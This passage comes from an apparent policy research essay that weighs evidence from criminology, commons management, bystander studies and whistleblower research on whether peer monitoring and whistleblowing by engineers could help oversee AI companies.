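Another objection is that violence may destroy trust, rather than trust preventing violence, since people who have seen shootings on their street have good reason to stay indoors. Chicago neighbourhoods with more homicides between 1988 and 1990 had less collective efficacy in 1995, with a correlation of −0.55. When the researchers controlled for those earlier homicides, the link with homicides in 1995 weakened but did not disappear. Applying the new estimate to the same gap between neighbourhoods reduces the 40% difference to about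 32%. Sampson and his colleagues acknowledged that they had not proved cause and effect.

Sampson and Raudenbush, in *Systematic Social Observation of Public Spaces*, later addressed part of the problem by measuring disorder without asking residents about it. Their team videotaped more than 23,000 street segments in 196 Chicago neighbourhoods and rated the disorder visible on the tapes. Collective efficacy was again associated with lower crime, but the researchers still had to use a survey to measure collective efficacy.

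A better test is to follow the same neighbourhoods over several years. John Hipp and Rebecca Wickes did this for 148 neighbourhoods in Brisbane, Australia, in *Violence in Urban Neighborhoods* (2017). They found no direct relationship between collective efficacy and violent crime over time, but they did find an indirect one, in which collective efficacy and disadvantage affected each other, as did disadvantage and violence. Brisbane is much less violent than Chicago was in the 1990s, which may make an effect harder to detect. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat the Chicago figures as an estimate of how much violence more collective efficacy would prevent.

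*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationship between policing and collective efficacy* (2023) combined 16 studies, 12 of them observational. Trust in the police was the only aspect of policing significantly linked to collective efficacy. Residents who saw the police as effective and supportive also expected more of their neighbours. Either could cause the other, but the finding gives some reason to doubt that people look after each other best when the authorities stay away.

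### Attempts to build informal control

A company could do little to create collective efficacy if it came only from decades of stable neighbourhood life. In *Assets Coming Together (ACT) at Crime Hot Spots*, Weisburd, Gill and colleagues (2018) tested whether police officers could build it in Brooklyn Park, a Minneapolis suburb where about 2% of streets produce half the crime. They chose 42 small high-crime areas, grouped them by land use and past crime, and randomly assigned half to a new programme and half to normal policing.

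Patrol officers ran the programme between calls, spending just under six hours a month on each area for 16 months. They began by looking for residents, business owners and local groups who might help, and found 405, or about 19 per area. They introduced these people to one another at block parties and meetings, then worked with them on problems that bothered residents, often minor ones. In one area they studied speeding traffic, and in another a resident donated basketball hoops.

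The researchers surveyed about 300 people before the programme and about 300 afterwards. The share who said they had worked with neighbours on a problem held steady in the programme areas but fell sharply in the control areas. People in the programme areas also became more likely, relative to those in the control areas, to say they had spoken to a police officer about a problem. The survey's general measure of collective efficacy rose by similar amounts in both, so the programme affected what people did without affecting what they expected of their neighbours. Afterwards, people in the programme areas felt less safe than those in the control areas.

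The effect on crime is unclear. Weisburd and colleagues found no significant difference in recorded crime, but with so few areas the study had only about a 22% chance of detecting an effect of the size usual for hot-spot policing. The programme also encouraged people to report more. The residents and business owners the officers recruited called the police more than 700 times, and on average over a third of the recruits in an area had never called before. Calls that did not lead to a recorded crime rose by 67% in the programme areas and 27% in the control areas. A rise of about 33% would be normal because the second period was four months longer.

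To correct for the extra reporting, Weisburd and colleagues multiplied recorded crime in the programme areas by 0.76 (1.27 divided by 1.67). On the corrected figures, crime fell by an average of four incidents per programme area and rose by an average of 13 per control area. They rightly call this analysis speculative, since nobody knows whether extra reporting inflated recorded crimes by the same proportion as calls. Even the corrected result was significant only by a lenient standard.

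An AI company would face the same difficulty if it encouraged its engineers to watch each other. Reports of skipped safety reviews might double in the first year, and the company would not know whether engineers were skipping more reviews or only reporting it more often.

Neighbourhood watch is a much larger attempt to organise peer monitoring. By 2000 it covered 27% of households in England and Wales, and 41% of Americans lived in communities with a scheme. Members look out for suspicious activity and report it to the police or a local coordinator. Many schemes also mark people's property and check the security of their homes.

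Bennett, Holloway and Farrington (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Neighborhood Watch*, combined 18 evaluations. They compared the change in crime in each watch area with the change elsewhere. On the Kirkholt estate in northern England, for example, burglaries fell from 512 to 317 in a year, while in the rest of the police subdivision they rose from 2,843 to 2,880. The resulting ratio is (512 × 2,880) ÷ (317 × 2,843), or 1.64, which means burglary in Kirkholt fell by about 39% relative to its surroundings. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect. The average across all the evaluations was 1.19 or 1.36, depending on how much extra weight the largest ones received, so crime was 16% or 26% lower than if the watch areas had followed the trend elsewhere.

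These averages are probably too high. None of the evaluations assigned areas at random, so some schemes may have started when crime was unusually high and about to fall anyway. Published evaluations reported larger effects than unpublished ones. Bennett and colleagues also had to leave many evaluations out of the average because they lacked the necessary figures, and only 28% of those showed a benefit, compared with 78% of those included. In Acton, in London, burglary rose by 37% after a scheme began, while it fell by 28% in a similar area without one. Bennett and colleagues' *A Review of the Effectiveness of Neighbourhood Watch* concludes more cautiously that about half the schemes worked and just under half showed no evidence of success.

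It is also hard to say why the successful schemes worked. Kirkholt's residents, for example, received better home security and victim support as well as a watch scheme. Few evaluations measured whether neighbours intervened more often, and researchers stopped producing evaluations in the mid-1990s.

The strongest experiments come from communities that share a forest or a water supply. Everyone benefits if the group uses less, but each person gains by taking more. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reports coordinated trials in six countries, which randomly assigned 400 communities to begin monitoring the resource and compared them with 347 others.

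| Country | Shared resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water in cities | Pollution by residents and industry | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
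| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

Purohit's brief of the same title explains how the programmes worked. Partner organisations trained local people as monitors and paid them to report every month or quarter for at least a year. The results went to residents through leaflets, posters or meetings, and usually also to whoever managed the resource. In five of the countries, at least 80% of the communities kept up the monitoring in every quarter. The share was lower in Brazil, where the partners had a weaker local presence and some communities couldn't use the equipment.

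Monitoring reduced the use or degradation of the resource, and residents became more satisfied with it and better informed about it. These effects, which Slough and colleagues describe as modest, were largest where the problem was worst. But people's norms against overuse did not change consistently, and neither did their willingness to help protect the resource, which improved in Liberia and got worse in Peru.

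In both these trials and Brooklyn Park, behaviour changed more than attitudes did, so a company may not need to transform its culture before starting peer monitoring. However, the programmes relied on paid work rather than goodwill. On-duty police officers organised the residents of Brooklyn Park, and the village monitors received money for their reports. An AI company that wanted similar results would probably have to give some engineers time to check each other's projects and count it as part of their job.

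### Informal control without the police

All the neighbourhood studies took place in areas that had police. Residents of every area in Chicago and Brooklyn Park could call them, and neighbourhood watch members could do little with what they saw except report it to them. The studies therefore can't show how much informal control would achieve alone, which anyone who wants to replace state oversight of AI needs to know.

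In 1985, the sociologist Albert Hunter distinguished three levels of social control (private, parochial and public) and argued that they depend on each other. The table applies them to the engineer who found the unreviewed pathogen project.

| Level | Who exercises control | In a neighbourhood | In an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Family and close friends | A mother stops her son from going out with a gang | A friend persuades the colleague to pause the project |
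| Parochial | Neighbours, schools, churches and local businesses | A shopkeeper tells a school that pupils are skipping class | Other teams refuse to share data until a review takes place |
| Public | Police and other outside agencies | Officers respond to a call about a fight | The state attorney general investigates a report |

Private control depends on affection, so it does little to restrain a stranger. Parochial control reaches more people, but those who exercise it, such as shopkeepers, can't arrest anyone. At the company, the other teams could slow the project but would struggle to stop it if the chief executive gave it dedicated data and staff.

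Patrick Carr studied how the levels of control fit together in *Clean Streets* (2005), based on five years of fieldwork in a white, mostly working-class Chicago neighbourhood he called Beltway. Residents cared about the area, but many were unwilling to confront teenagers on the street, partly because they feared retaliation. After a gang shooting killed two teenage girls in 1995, residents became more active, mostly through meetings and local groups supported by the police and the city rather than by intervening face to face. Carr called this mixture the "new parochialism".

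Beltway is only one neighbourhood, but it suggests another reading of the Chicago survey. Respondents who said their neighbours would deal with a problem may have meant that the neighbours would call the authorities rather than confront anyone. If so, part of what the survey measured as informal control depends on having a competent authority to call.

The best evidence for control without the state comes from rural communities. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom examined some that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, no one could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined anyone who broke the rule and was allowed to keep half of each fine, which gave him a good reason to enforce it.

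Ostrom found that long-lasting systems tended to use graduated sanctions, with a small penalty for a first offence and larger ones for repeated or serious offences. This makes sense when people have to go on living together, because someone who takes too much water once may have made a mistake or be facing a ruined harvest, and a heavy fine might turn them against the arrangement. A light penalty still shows everyone else that the monitors are paying attention.

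A company could use the same approach for routine breaches. An engineer who missed one safety review might get a reminder from a colleague. After a second missed review, the team might lose access to its chips for a week, and after a third, the engineer might lose their job. But graduated sanctions work only if the group can survive the first offence, so they are much less suitable for a single experiment that could cause a catastrophe. They also require someone who can penalise every member, and a company's engineers can't fine its chief executive.

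Ostrom also didn't think local groups could ignore the state. In the systems that lasted, governments recognised people's right to make their own rules. *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management* (Cudney-Bueno and Basurto, 2009) describes fishers in the Gulf of California who set up and policed their own marine reserves. The fishers controlled each other successfully at first, and stocks grew quickly. News of this success then attracted poachers from elsewhere, who had never agreed to the rules and whom the fishers had no authority to keep out. Local people began to break the rules as well.

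If informal control depends on the police, it might weaken when people lose faith in them. Desmond and colleagues tested this with 911 calls in Milwaukee. In October 2004, a group of mostly off-duty police officers severely beat Frank Jude, an unarmed black man, outside a party. The public learned of the beating in February 2005, when the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* published the story with a photograph of his injuries.

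The researchers counted weekly crime-related calls in 596 small areas, most with about 1,000 residents. They estimated the trend before the newspaper story and compared it with the calls made afterwards, controlling for the season and the amount of recorded crime. They concluded that the city received about 22,200 fewer calls over more than a year than it otherwise would have, with over half of the drop in black neighbourhoods. Calls from black neighbourhoods had not changed in the weeks between the beating and the story.

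In *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, Zoorob (2020) found that this result depended on an unusual final week of data, 47 weeks after the story. Desmond and colleagues had fitted a curve to the weeks after publication, and an extreme value at one end of a curve can change its whole shape, including the size of the apparent drop at the start. When Zoorob left out the final week, the story had no statistically significant effect on calls about violence or on calls overall. Two other methods, which put less weight on distant weeks, also showed no decline.

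Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2020), in *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting*, agreed that the unusual week needed scrutiny but maintained that there was an effect. They noted that the newspaper published the story in February. Calls are usually low in winter and rise towards summer, so the raw numbers could go up even if people had become less willing to call.

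The seasonal point is reasonable, but it explains only why a fall might be hard to see in the raw numbers. The figure of 22,200 lost calls is not robust enough to rely on. It is still plausible that people report less to an authority they distrust, and the 2023 review is consistent with that, but the Milwaukee data do not establish it.

### From neighbourhoods to AI companies

Nobody appears to have measured collective efficacy inside an AI company, so any comparison has to start from the conditions that seem to help informal control elsewhere. These include visible offences, agreed rules, a stable group, a personal stake in preventing the harm, and someone to call.

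Anyone walking down a street can recognise graffiti or a fight. An engineer can spot a skipped review only if the company keeps a shared log and the engineer knows enough to understand what the missing entry means. These conditions hold fairly well for ordinary projects at an open company, but they fail when managers split a project into pieces or give most of the work to AI agents.

AI developers also agree only partly on the rules. The Chicago questions were about behaviour that most adults dislike, such as children spraying graffiti on a building. Engineers at an AI company may agree that a colleague should not ignore a written safety policy, particularly where SB 53 makes that illegal. They are much less likely to agree on whether a project that follows every rule is too dangerous to continue. Peer monitoring is therefore better suited to enforcing existing rules than to deciding what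 the rules should be.

Stability is probably the condition that a single company meets least well. The Chicago researchers measured it partly by the share of people who had lived in the same house five years earlier, and found that more stable neighbourhoods had more collective efficacy. Anthropic was founded only in 2021, so very few of its staff in 2026 could have been there five years earlier. The profession may be more stable, because researchers who change employers often stay in the field. Their former colleagues can remember what they did but can no longer see the log.

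Residents have a stake in the safety of their own street, and homeowners also have a financial one, because crime can reduce the value of their houses. AI company staff would suffer from a catastrophe too, but so would everyone else, so an engineer who stops a dangerous project gets only a tiny share of the benefit. An employee who owns company shares could even lose money if a report delays an important model. This condition therefore mostly fails for serious public harms, although staff do have a stake in avoiding a scandal that would damage the company.

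Engineers in California can report concerns to the attorney general, who cannot halt a training run, whereas a resident who reports a fight can expect someone to come and break it up. Access to an authority that can intervene is the only condition that a government can improve directly, and it would also weaken the most if peer monitoring replaced state oversight.

None of the five conditions holds fully, so even a generous reading of the neighbourhood research gives little support for relying on colleagues alone. But the conditions vary between companies, and a company could adapt the Chicago survey to find out how it compares. The survey could ask engineers how likely their colleagues would be to step in if a team skipped a required review, hid a bad test result or kept training a model after it had passed a safety limit. If answers varied between teams much as they did between Chicago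 neighbourhoods, about 20 answers per team would give a fairly reliable score, though many teams are smaller than that.

The questions would have to be specific because collective efficacy, as Sampson and his colleagues stressed, relates to particular tasks. A team that is good at catching bugs may still be bad at challenging its manager. Because the Brooklyn Park trial found that acts and expectations can change separately, the company should also count how often engineers questioned a project and how often the project changed as a result. It could copy the trial's design by giving a random half of its teams paid time to check each other's safety reviews. An outside auditor could then plant a few harmless breaches in the shared log and compare how many each group noticed and challenged.

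## When people report colleagues and when they stay silent

In two large surveys, about two-thirds of American doctors who knew of a dangerous colleague said they had reported them, and just under 60% of suspected scientific fraud reached university officials. This suggests that silence is common but not the rule. Witnesses stay silent for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not address the others. For example, a promise of protection does little for someone who isn't sure that a colleague has broken a rule.

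### Waiting for someone else

Witnesses may each leave a problem to the others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom until one of the group seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four.

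Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, turned the problem into a game in which one volunteer is enough to help everyone but has to bear a cost. Suppose n engineers know that the pathogen project has skipped its review. Each values stopping it at b, reporting costs c, which is less than b, and nobody can see what the others decide. The solution takes four steps:

- An engineer who reports is sure to get b − c.
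- An engineer who stays silent pays nothing, and gets b if at least one of the others reports. If each of the others stays silent with probability q, silence is worth b × (1 − q^(n−1)).
- In the symmetric equilibrium, all the engineers use the same q and none can do better by changing. This requires the two options to be equally good, so q^(n−1) = c/b.
- The chance that all n stay silent is q^n, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

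The table shows the result when reporting costs half as much as the engineer values stopping the project.

| Witnesses | Chance that each one reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 50% |

In Diekmann's game, a larger group of witnesses is less likely to produce a report, because each person relies more on the others, and this outweighs the greater number of people who could report. As the group grows, the chance that everyone stays silent approaches c/b, where c is what a witness loses by reporting and b is what each witness gains if anyone reports. Reducing the loss therefore helps even in a very large group. If the loss starts at half the gain, halving it would cut the chance that ten witnesses all stay silent from 46% to 21%.

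Laboratory experiments support only half of this theory. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had people play the game in groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but contrary to the theory, larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer. The benefit to each player was four times the cost of volunteering, so the theory gives a 22% chance that nobody in a group of 12 volunteers. An online textbook chapter, *Application*, fits a model to the same data in which each member of a group of 12 volunteers about 20% of the time, which implies only a 7% chance that nobody does.

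Goeree and colleagues attribute their result to people not following the equilibrium exactly. Some volunteer when a perfectly rational person would leave it to others, and a large group is likely to contain at least one of them. The result is typical. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) notes that experiments tend to confirm the prediction about individuals but not the one about groups.

Some people also prefer to be the one who acts. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave $10 to all but one member of each group, then let the others volunteer to give up a small sum to help that person. When helping was anonymous, 22% of people volunteered at the first possible moment if it cost $1, and 15% if it cost $4, although waiting might have let someone else pay. Public recognition raised these shares to 36% and 19%. If 15% of witnesses always act, the chance that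 a group of ten includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.85^10, or 80%. But risking a career is much harder than giving up $4, and even the increase from $1 to $4 came with a smaller share of eager volunteers.

Whether people volunteer may depend more on the purpose of the task than on the size of the group. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people online to rate comments for hate speech. They then asked each team for a volunteer to rate another 30 comments, which would earn everyone on the team a bonus. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Team size did matter in a further experiment, when they told workers that the extra ratings had no purpose beyond the bonus. People were also more likely to volunteer if they expected a teammate to do so, which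 is the opposite of free-riding. An engineer who believes that safety reviews matter and expects colleagues to speak up may therefore behave differently from the player in Diekmann's game.

The best evidence from real emergencies is also encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. On average, 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, but at least one person intervened in 91% of the conflicts. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would help by 1.1, so ten more would multiply them by about 2.6.

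Darley and Latané's figures are consistent with this. If each of five listeners independently has a 31% chance of fetching help, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%, almost the same as for a student who thought nobody else was listening.

PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* notes that the camera study by Philpot and colleagues counted even a calming touch as help, and that many of the bystanders may have been drinking. The study also can't show that the extra bystanders caused the extra help. Even so, its findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that crowds normally stand by.

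Confidential reporting could make diffusion of responsibility worse at an AI company than at a street fight, where bystanders can see that nobody has stepped in yet. An engineer doesn't know whether a colleague has already written to the attorney general. The company could provide some of this information by noting in its shared log that someone had questioned a project, without naming the person.

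### Loyalty and self-protection

Doctors already have a duty to watch each other, and supporters of peer monitoring might want a similar one for engineers. Many American states legally require doctors to report colleagues who are unfit to practise, and the American Medical Association's code of ethics also requires it. DesRoches, Rao and colleagues surveyed 1,891 doctors in 2009 for *Physicians’ Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences*, and only 64% completely agreed that doctors should report every colleague who is significantly impaired or incompetent.

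In the previous three years, 309 of the doctors (17%) had personally known of such a colleague in their own workplace. Of these, 67% had reported the most recent one. The researchers also asked all 309 why they had ever failed to report someone in that period:

| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 309 doctors |
|---|---|
| Someone else was taking care of the problem | 19% |
| Nothing would happen as a result | 15% |
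| Fear of retribution | 12% |
| It was not their responsibility | 10% |
| The colleague would be punished too harshly | 9% |

Fewer than one in ten gave the last reason in the table, which is the closest to loyalty. People may be reluctant to admit that they protected a friend, but on this evidence loyalty is a smaller obstacle than the belief that someone else is dealing with the problem. The true rate of silence is probably higher than the rate in the survey, since doctors had to admit breaking a professional rule.

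Doctors who worked alone or with one partner were the least likely to report, at 44%, compared with 76% in hospitals and clinics. Diekmann's game would predict the opposite, because a doctor with few colleagues can't rely on someone else to report. DesRoches and colleagues suggest that doctors in small practices may not know the procedure, or may depend on other local doctors to send them patients. The 44% figure comes from only 63 doctors, but it casts some doubt on the hope that if AI agents replaced all but five people on a project, each of the five would feel responsible enough to make up for the missing witnesses.

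Scientists report each other at a similar rate. In *Repairing research integrity*, Titus, Wells and Rhoades (2008) asked 2,212 researchers with federal health grants about fabrication, falsification and plagiarism in their departments. Respondents had seen 201 likely cases in three years. University officials heard about 58% of the cases, and 37% went unreported. Some witnesses may have been reluctant to cast suspicion on a colleague, according to CAUT's *Survey exposes surprisingly high rates of research fraud among US scientists*.

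Many cases also disappear after someone reports them. The survey implies about 2,325 suspected cases a year among researchers funded by the US health department, of which about 1,350 are reported to a university (Gill, 2008, *US research fraud poll sparks alarm*). Universities send the federal Office of Research Integrity an average of 24 investigation reports a year (Fisher, 2008, *Survey*), fewer than two for every hundred suspicions reported to them. Universities may be right to dismiss many of these suspicions after a first look, but they also have grants and reputations to protect. A company judging a report about its own best project would have a similar conflict of interest.

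What looks like loyalty can be self-protection. An engineer who confirms that a colleague skipped a review may have to explain why their own project skipped one too. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, builds a mathematical model of this problem in British hospitals. One person makes a report, colleagues decide whether to back it, and managers accept it only if enough of them do. In the model, colleagues back a report if they think the wrongdoing is more severe than a threshold:

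threshold = [k + H + D × s/(1 − s)] ÷ B

Here k is the time and trouble of giving evidence, and H is the expected harm from investigators looking into the witness's own conduct. D is how much better off a silent colleague is than a supportive one if managers reject the report, and s is the share of colleagues whose support managers need. B is the credit a witness gets per unit of severity when managers accept the report.

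Suppose k is 5, H is 10, D is 20 and B is 10, in arbitrary units. If managers need half the colleagues to agree, the threshold is (5 + 10 + 20) ÷ 10, or 3.5. If they need three-quarters, it rises to 7.5, because each colleague is more worried about supporting a report that fails. An amnesty for witnesses that reduced H to zero would lower the threshold from 3.5 to 2.5 when half must agree.

The formula does not include how managers treat the person who made the original report, so Ercole argues that employment protection can increase reports without leading managers to accept more of them. Ercole instead proposes an amnesty for colleagues who give evidence, modelled on the leniency that competition authorities offer to price-fixing cartel members who confess. The amnesty would also protect some people who deserve punishment.

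Nobody has tested the model against data, but Ercole gives examples of the behaviour it describes. When consultants at the Countess of Chester Hospital raised the alarm about deaths of newborn babies, executives made them apologise in writing to the nurse they had reported. At University Hospitals Birmingham, a review found that colleagues as well as managers labelled people who raised concerns as difficult or clinically weak.

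Colleagues may stay silent about people at any level. In *Assessing research misconduct in Iran*, 73% of medical academics thought a typical research coordinator would not report a senior investigator who broke the rules, and 70% thought the coordinator would not report an ordinary team member. These are expectations rather than observed behaviour. Academics who rated their institution's misconduct policies as effective were more likely to expect a report, which suggests that witnesses consider what will happen afterwards.

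### Doubt about whether anything is wrong

Some of the doctors who kept quiet may have been right to. According to a comment from NEJM on the survey, incompetence is not always clear-cut in medicine, and DesRoches and colleagues accept that what one doctor saw as incompetence may have been a disagreement about treatment. An engineer who notices that a review is missing can be just as unsure whether anyone has done something wrong.

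Doubt makes silence more likely in Diekmann's game. If a witness thinks the project breaks the rule with probability p, and gains nothing from reporting an innocent one, the expected benefit of a report falls from b to p × b. When c is half of b and ten witnesses are each 60% sure, the chance that nobody reports is (0.5 ÷ 0.6)^(10/9), or 82%, compared with 46% when they are certain. If they are less than 50% sure, nobody reports.

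People sometimes punish others even when they are unsure what those others did. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), Kristoffel Grechenig, Andreas Nicklisch and Christian Thöni had players decide how much of their own money to put into a fund that benefited the whole group. Players could then pay to reduce each other's earnings. This kind of punishment usually raises contributions when players know exactly what everyone contributed, but the researchers sometimes gave them wrong information. Players still punished each other readily, even when the information was very inaccurate. With more than a little inaccuracy, however, punishment no longer sustained cooperation and left the group worse off.

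The experiment was very different from life at an AI company, where accusing a colleague is much more awkward than clicking a button in a laboratory. But it suggests that doubt can lead peers to punish the innocent as well as to ignore the guilty. If engineers refused to work with a colleague because they had misread a log, they would do harm and might make others less willing to record their results openly. Somebody has to check the facts before anyone imposes a penalty, and that person should not be a friend or rival of the accused.

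### Knowing without a duty to tell

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Most geneticists condemned the experiment. Its stated purpose was to protect the babies from HIV, but doctors already had safer ways to do that, and the editing might have caused unintended changes that the girls could pass on to their children.

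Several American scientists knew about He Jiankui's plan to create gene-edited babies months before the births became public. Matthew Porteus, who works on gene editing at Stanford University, told him early in 2018 that he strongly disapproved. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of his companies, learned of the pregnancy by email that April. According to emails the Associated Press obtained, Mello replied that the experiment put the child's health at risk and that he would rather not be kept informed. Mello remained an adviser until after the news broke.

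Objecting in private is the mildest form of peer monitoring, and here it failed. None of the scientists who knew about the experiment made it public before the twins were born. They had no clear legal duty to report a foreign colleague, and no international body was responsible for receiving such reports. Stanford later reviewed its own researchers' contacts with He and cleared them of misconduct. The Chinese authorities, who had the power to intervene, stopped his research after the announcement, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

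In 2021, an expert committee of the World Health Organization recommended that the organisation create a confidential way to report dangerous or unethical gene editing. With such a channel, the American scientists would at least have known whom to contact. A legal duty might have helped too, because people who report someone can more easily justify it to their friends if the law required it. But a third of the doctors in the 2009 survey who knew of a dangerous colleague had not reported the latest case, even though they had a professional duty to do so and, in many states, a legal one.

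### Retaliation

Most whistleblower laws address silence caused by fear of punishment. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines how often that fear is justified, using 30 cases picked at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one by the Government Accountability Project, a campaign group, and the other on Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, filling in 58 facts from interviews, news reports and academic work.

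Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of the 30 whistleblowers. The lower figure counts only clear cases, and the upper one adds those where the sources were unclear. Harassment was the most common form of retaliation (27% to 37%), followed by unfair dismissal (20% to 30%), and at least four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of about half of the whistleblowers, although it helped the careers of at least 17%.

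An engineer can't use these figures to estimate the likelihood of retaliation. Beri and Baker sampled only well-known whistleblowers who succeeded in getting their information out. The sample may exaggerate retaliation, because newspapers are more likely to cover someone who has lost a job, and an employee whose manager quietly fixes the problem will never appear on a list of notable cases. But it may understate retaliation, because it leaves out people whose employers frightened them into giving up. Thirty cases are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if the sample were random, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 39% and 73%.

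The sample also can't show how much retaliation discourages people, because everyone in it spoke up. Fear of retaliation was present in at least 43% of the cases, doubt that anyone would act on the report in at least 40%, and social pressure in at least 47%. Beri and Baker looked for information about colleagues who had kept quiet, but found too little to publish. The survey of doctors does include people who did not report, and fear of retribution came third among their reasons. But doctors usually report one individual, so they may have less to fear than an employee who accuses the whole company.

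At least 87% of the famous whistleblowers studied seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and at least a third also had a grudge. Only 13% sought anonymity, but the share is probably higher among whistleblowers in general, because people who stay anonymous are less likely to become famous. Half made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last one outside. People who start with a manager often give up on internal channels, so a system with only internal channels would lose many of them.

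Retaliation can also do lasting harm to someone who stays employed. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 people who exposed wrongdoing by drug companies, half of whom had stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. Reporting does not always reform the organisation, either. At least 67% of the organisations had had a whistleblower before the one in the sample, and at least 53% had another later. But most were very large, so some repeat cases would be expected anyway.

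### What rewards can change

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than the companies' auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). Journalists and industry-specific regulators each exposed 13%. AIWI's figure for whistleblowers is 40%, but the paper covers only large companies and mostly frauds against investors. No group exposed a majority, and nobody knows how many frauds remained hidden.

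Employees had good reason to be careful. Of the employees Dyck and his colleagues could identify, 82% said that they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. The researchers found that money was part of the reason some reported anyway. In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health companies receive a lot of public money, and the False Claims Act lets a person who exposes fraud against the government keep a share of what it recovers. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

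Congress extended whistleblower rewards to securities fraud in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. A reward helps offset what a witness loses by reporting, which makes silence less likely in Diekmann's game. The requirement for original information also gives witnesses a reason to hurry, because someone who waits for a colleague to report may lose the money.

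In experiments, rewards generally make people more likely to report wrongdoing, according to a review by Wallmeier (2023) that Beri and Baker cite. The review also found conflicting evidence on whether money weakens moral motives, which matters because many of the 30 whistleblowers seem to have had such motives. Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so their cases provide little evidence about how well rewards work.

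It is harder to find out whether rewards prevent fraud, because a rise in known cases may only reflect more reporting, as in Brooklyn Park. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, 2022) compares companies newly exposed by the federal scheme with companies that already faced similar state laws because state pension funds owned their shares. The scheme changed less for the second group, and accounting fraud became less likely at the newly exposed companies relative to that group. This is good evidence of deterrence, although companies that state pension funds choose to invest in may differ from the rest in ways that are hard to measure.

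A single disclosure can deter people who have never met the whistleblower. In 2008 the public learned that a former employee of LGT, a bank in Liechtenstein, had sold its customer records to the German government for several million euros. Niels Johannesen and Tim Stolper found that deposits in tax havens fell after the leak, presumably because customers of other banks feared that their records would be leaked too. Buying the records would not have had that effect if Germany had been unable to prosecute tax evaders.

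Rewards also attract bad reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Awards usually follow years after the tip, and more than half of that year's tips came from two individuals, so these numbers don't give a success rate. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they lead to a penalty, because companies have less reason to obey the law if innocent ones are punished often enough. Preventing wrongful penalties takes staff, and critics complain that the commission has only 30 to 50 people to sort its tips. Beri and Baker also recommend an advice service to help potential whistleblowers judge whether they have reasonable grounds to report, which would reduce both false reports and silence caused by doubt.

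The size of the penalty limits the reward. Beri and Baker point out that a reward larger than the penalty would let a whistleblower and a company break the law together and share the profit. They also think AI whistleblowers may need a higher percentage than the securities scheme offers, because these people may be giving up very lucrative careers in a small industry where people know each other. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum fine for one violation would be $300,000, which might not make up for even a year or two out of work.

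All of these schemes need a rule that someone has broken and an authority that can collect the penalty. The American scientists who knew about He Jiankui's experiment would have had no fine to share, nor would an engineer who reported a dangerous but legal project. A company could pay bonuses for internal reports, which might work well when its leaders want to find the breach, but if they are responsible for it, they would be paying employees to report them. Researchers or donors could set up a private prize fund, but they could not fine the company or force it to hand over its records, so they would have to pay for every award themselves and might be unable to verify reports.

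## Whistleblower programmes at AI companies

An engineer who wants to report a dangerous project at a large American AI developer has more options in December 2026 than two years earlier. The company must offer an anonymous internal channel, California's attorney general accepts reports, and the European Union's AI Office has an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of EU law. How well the law protects the engineer depends on their job, whom they tell and whether the danger is illegal.

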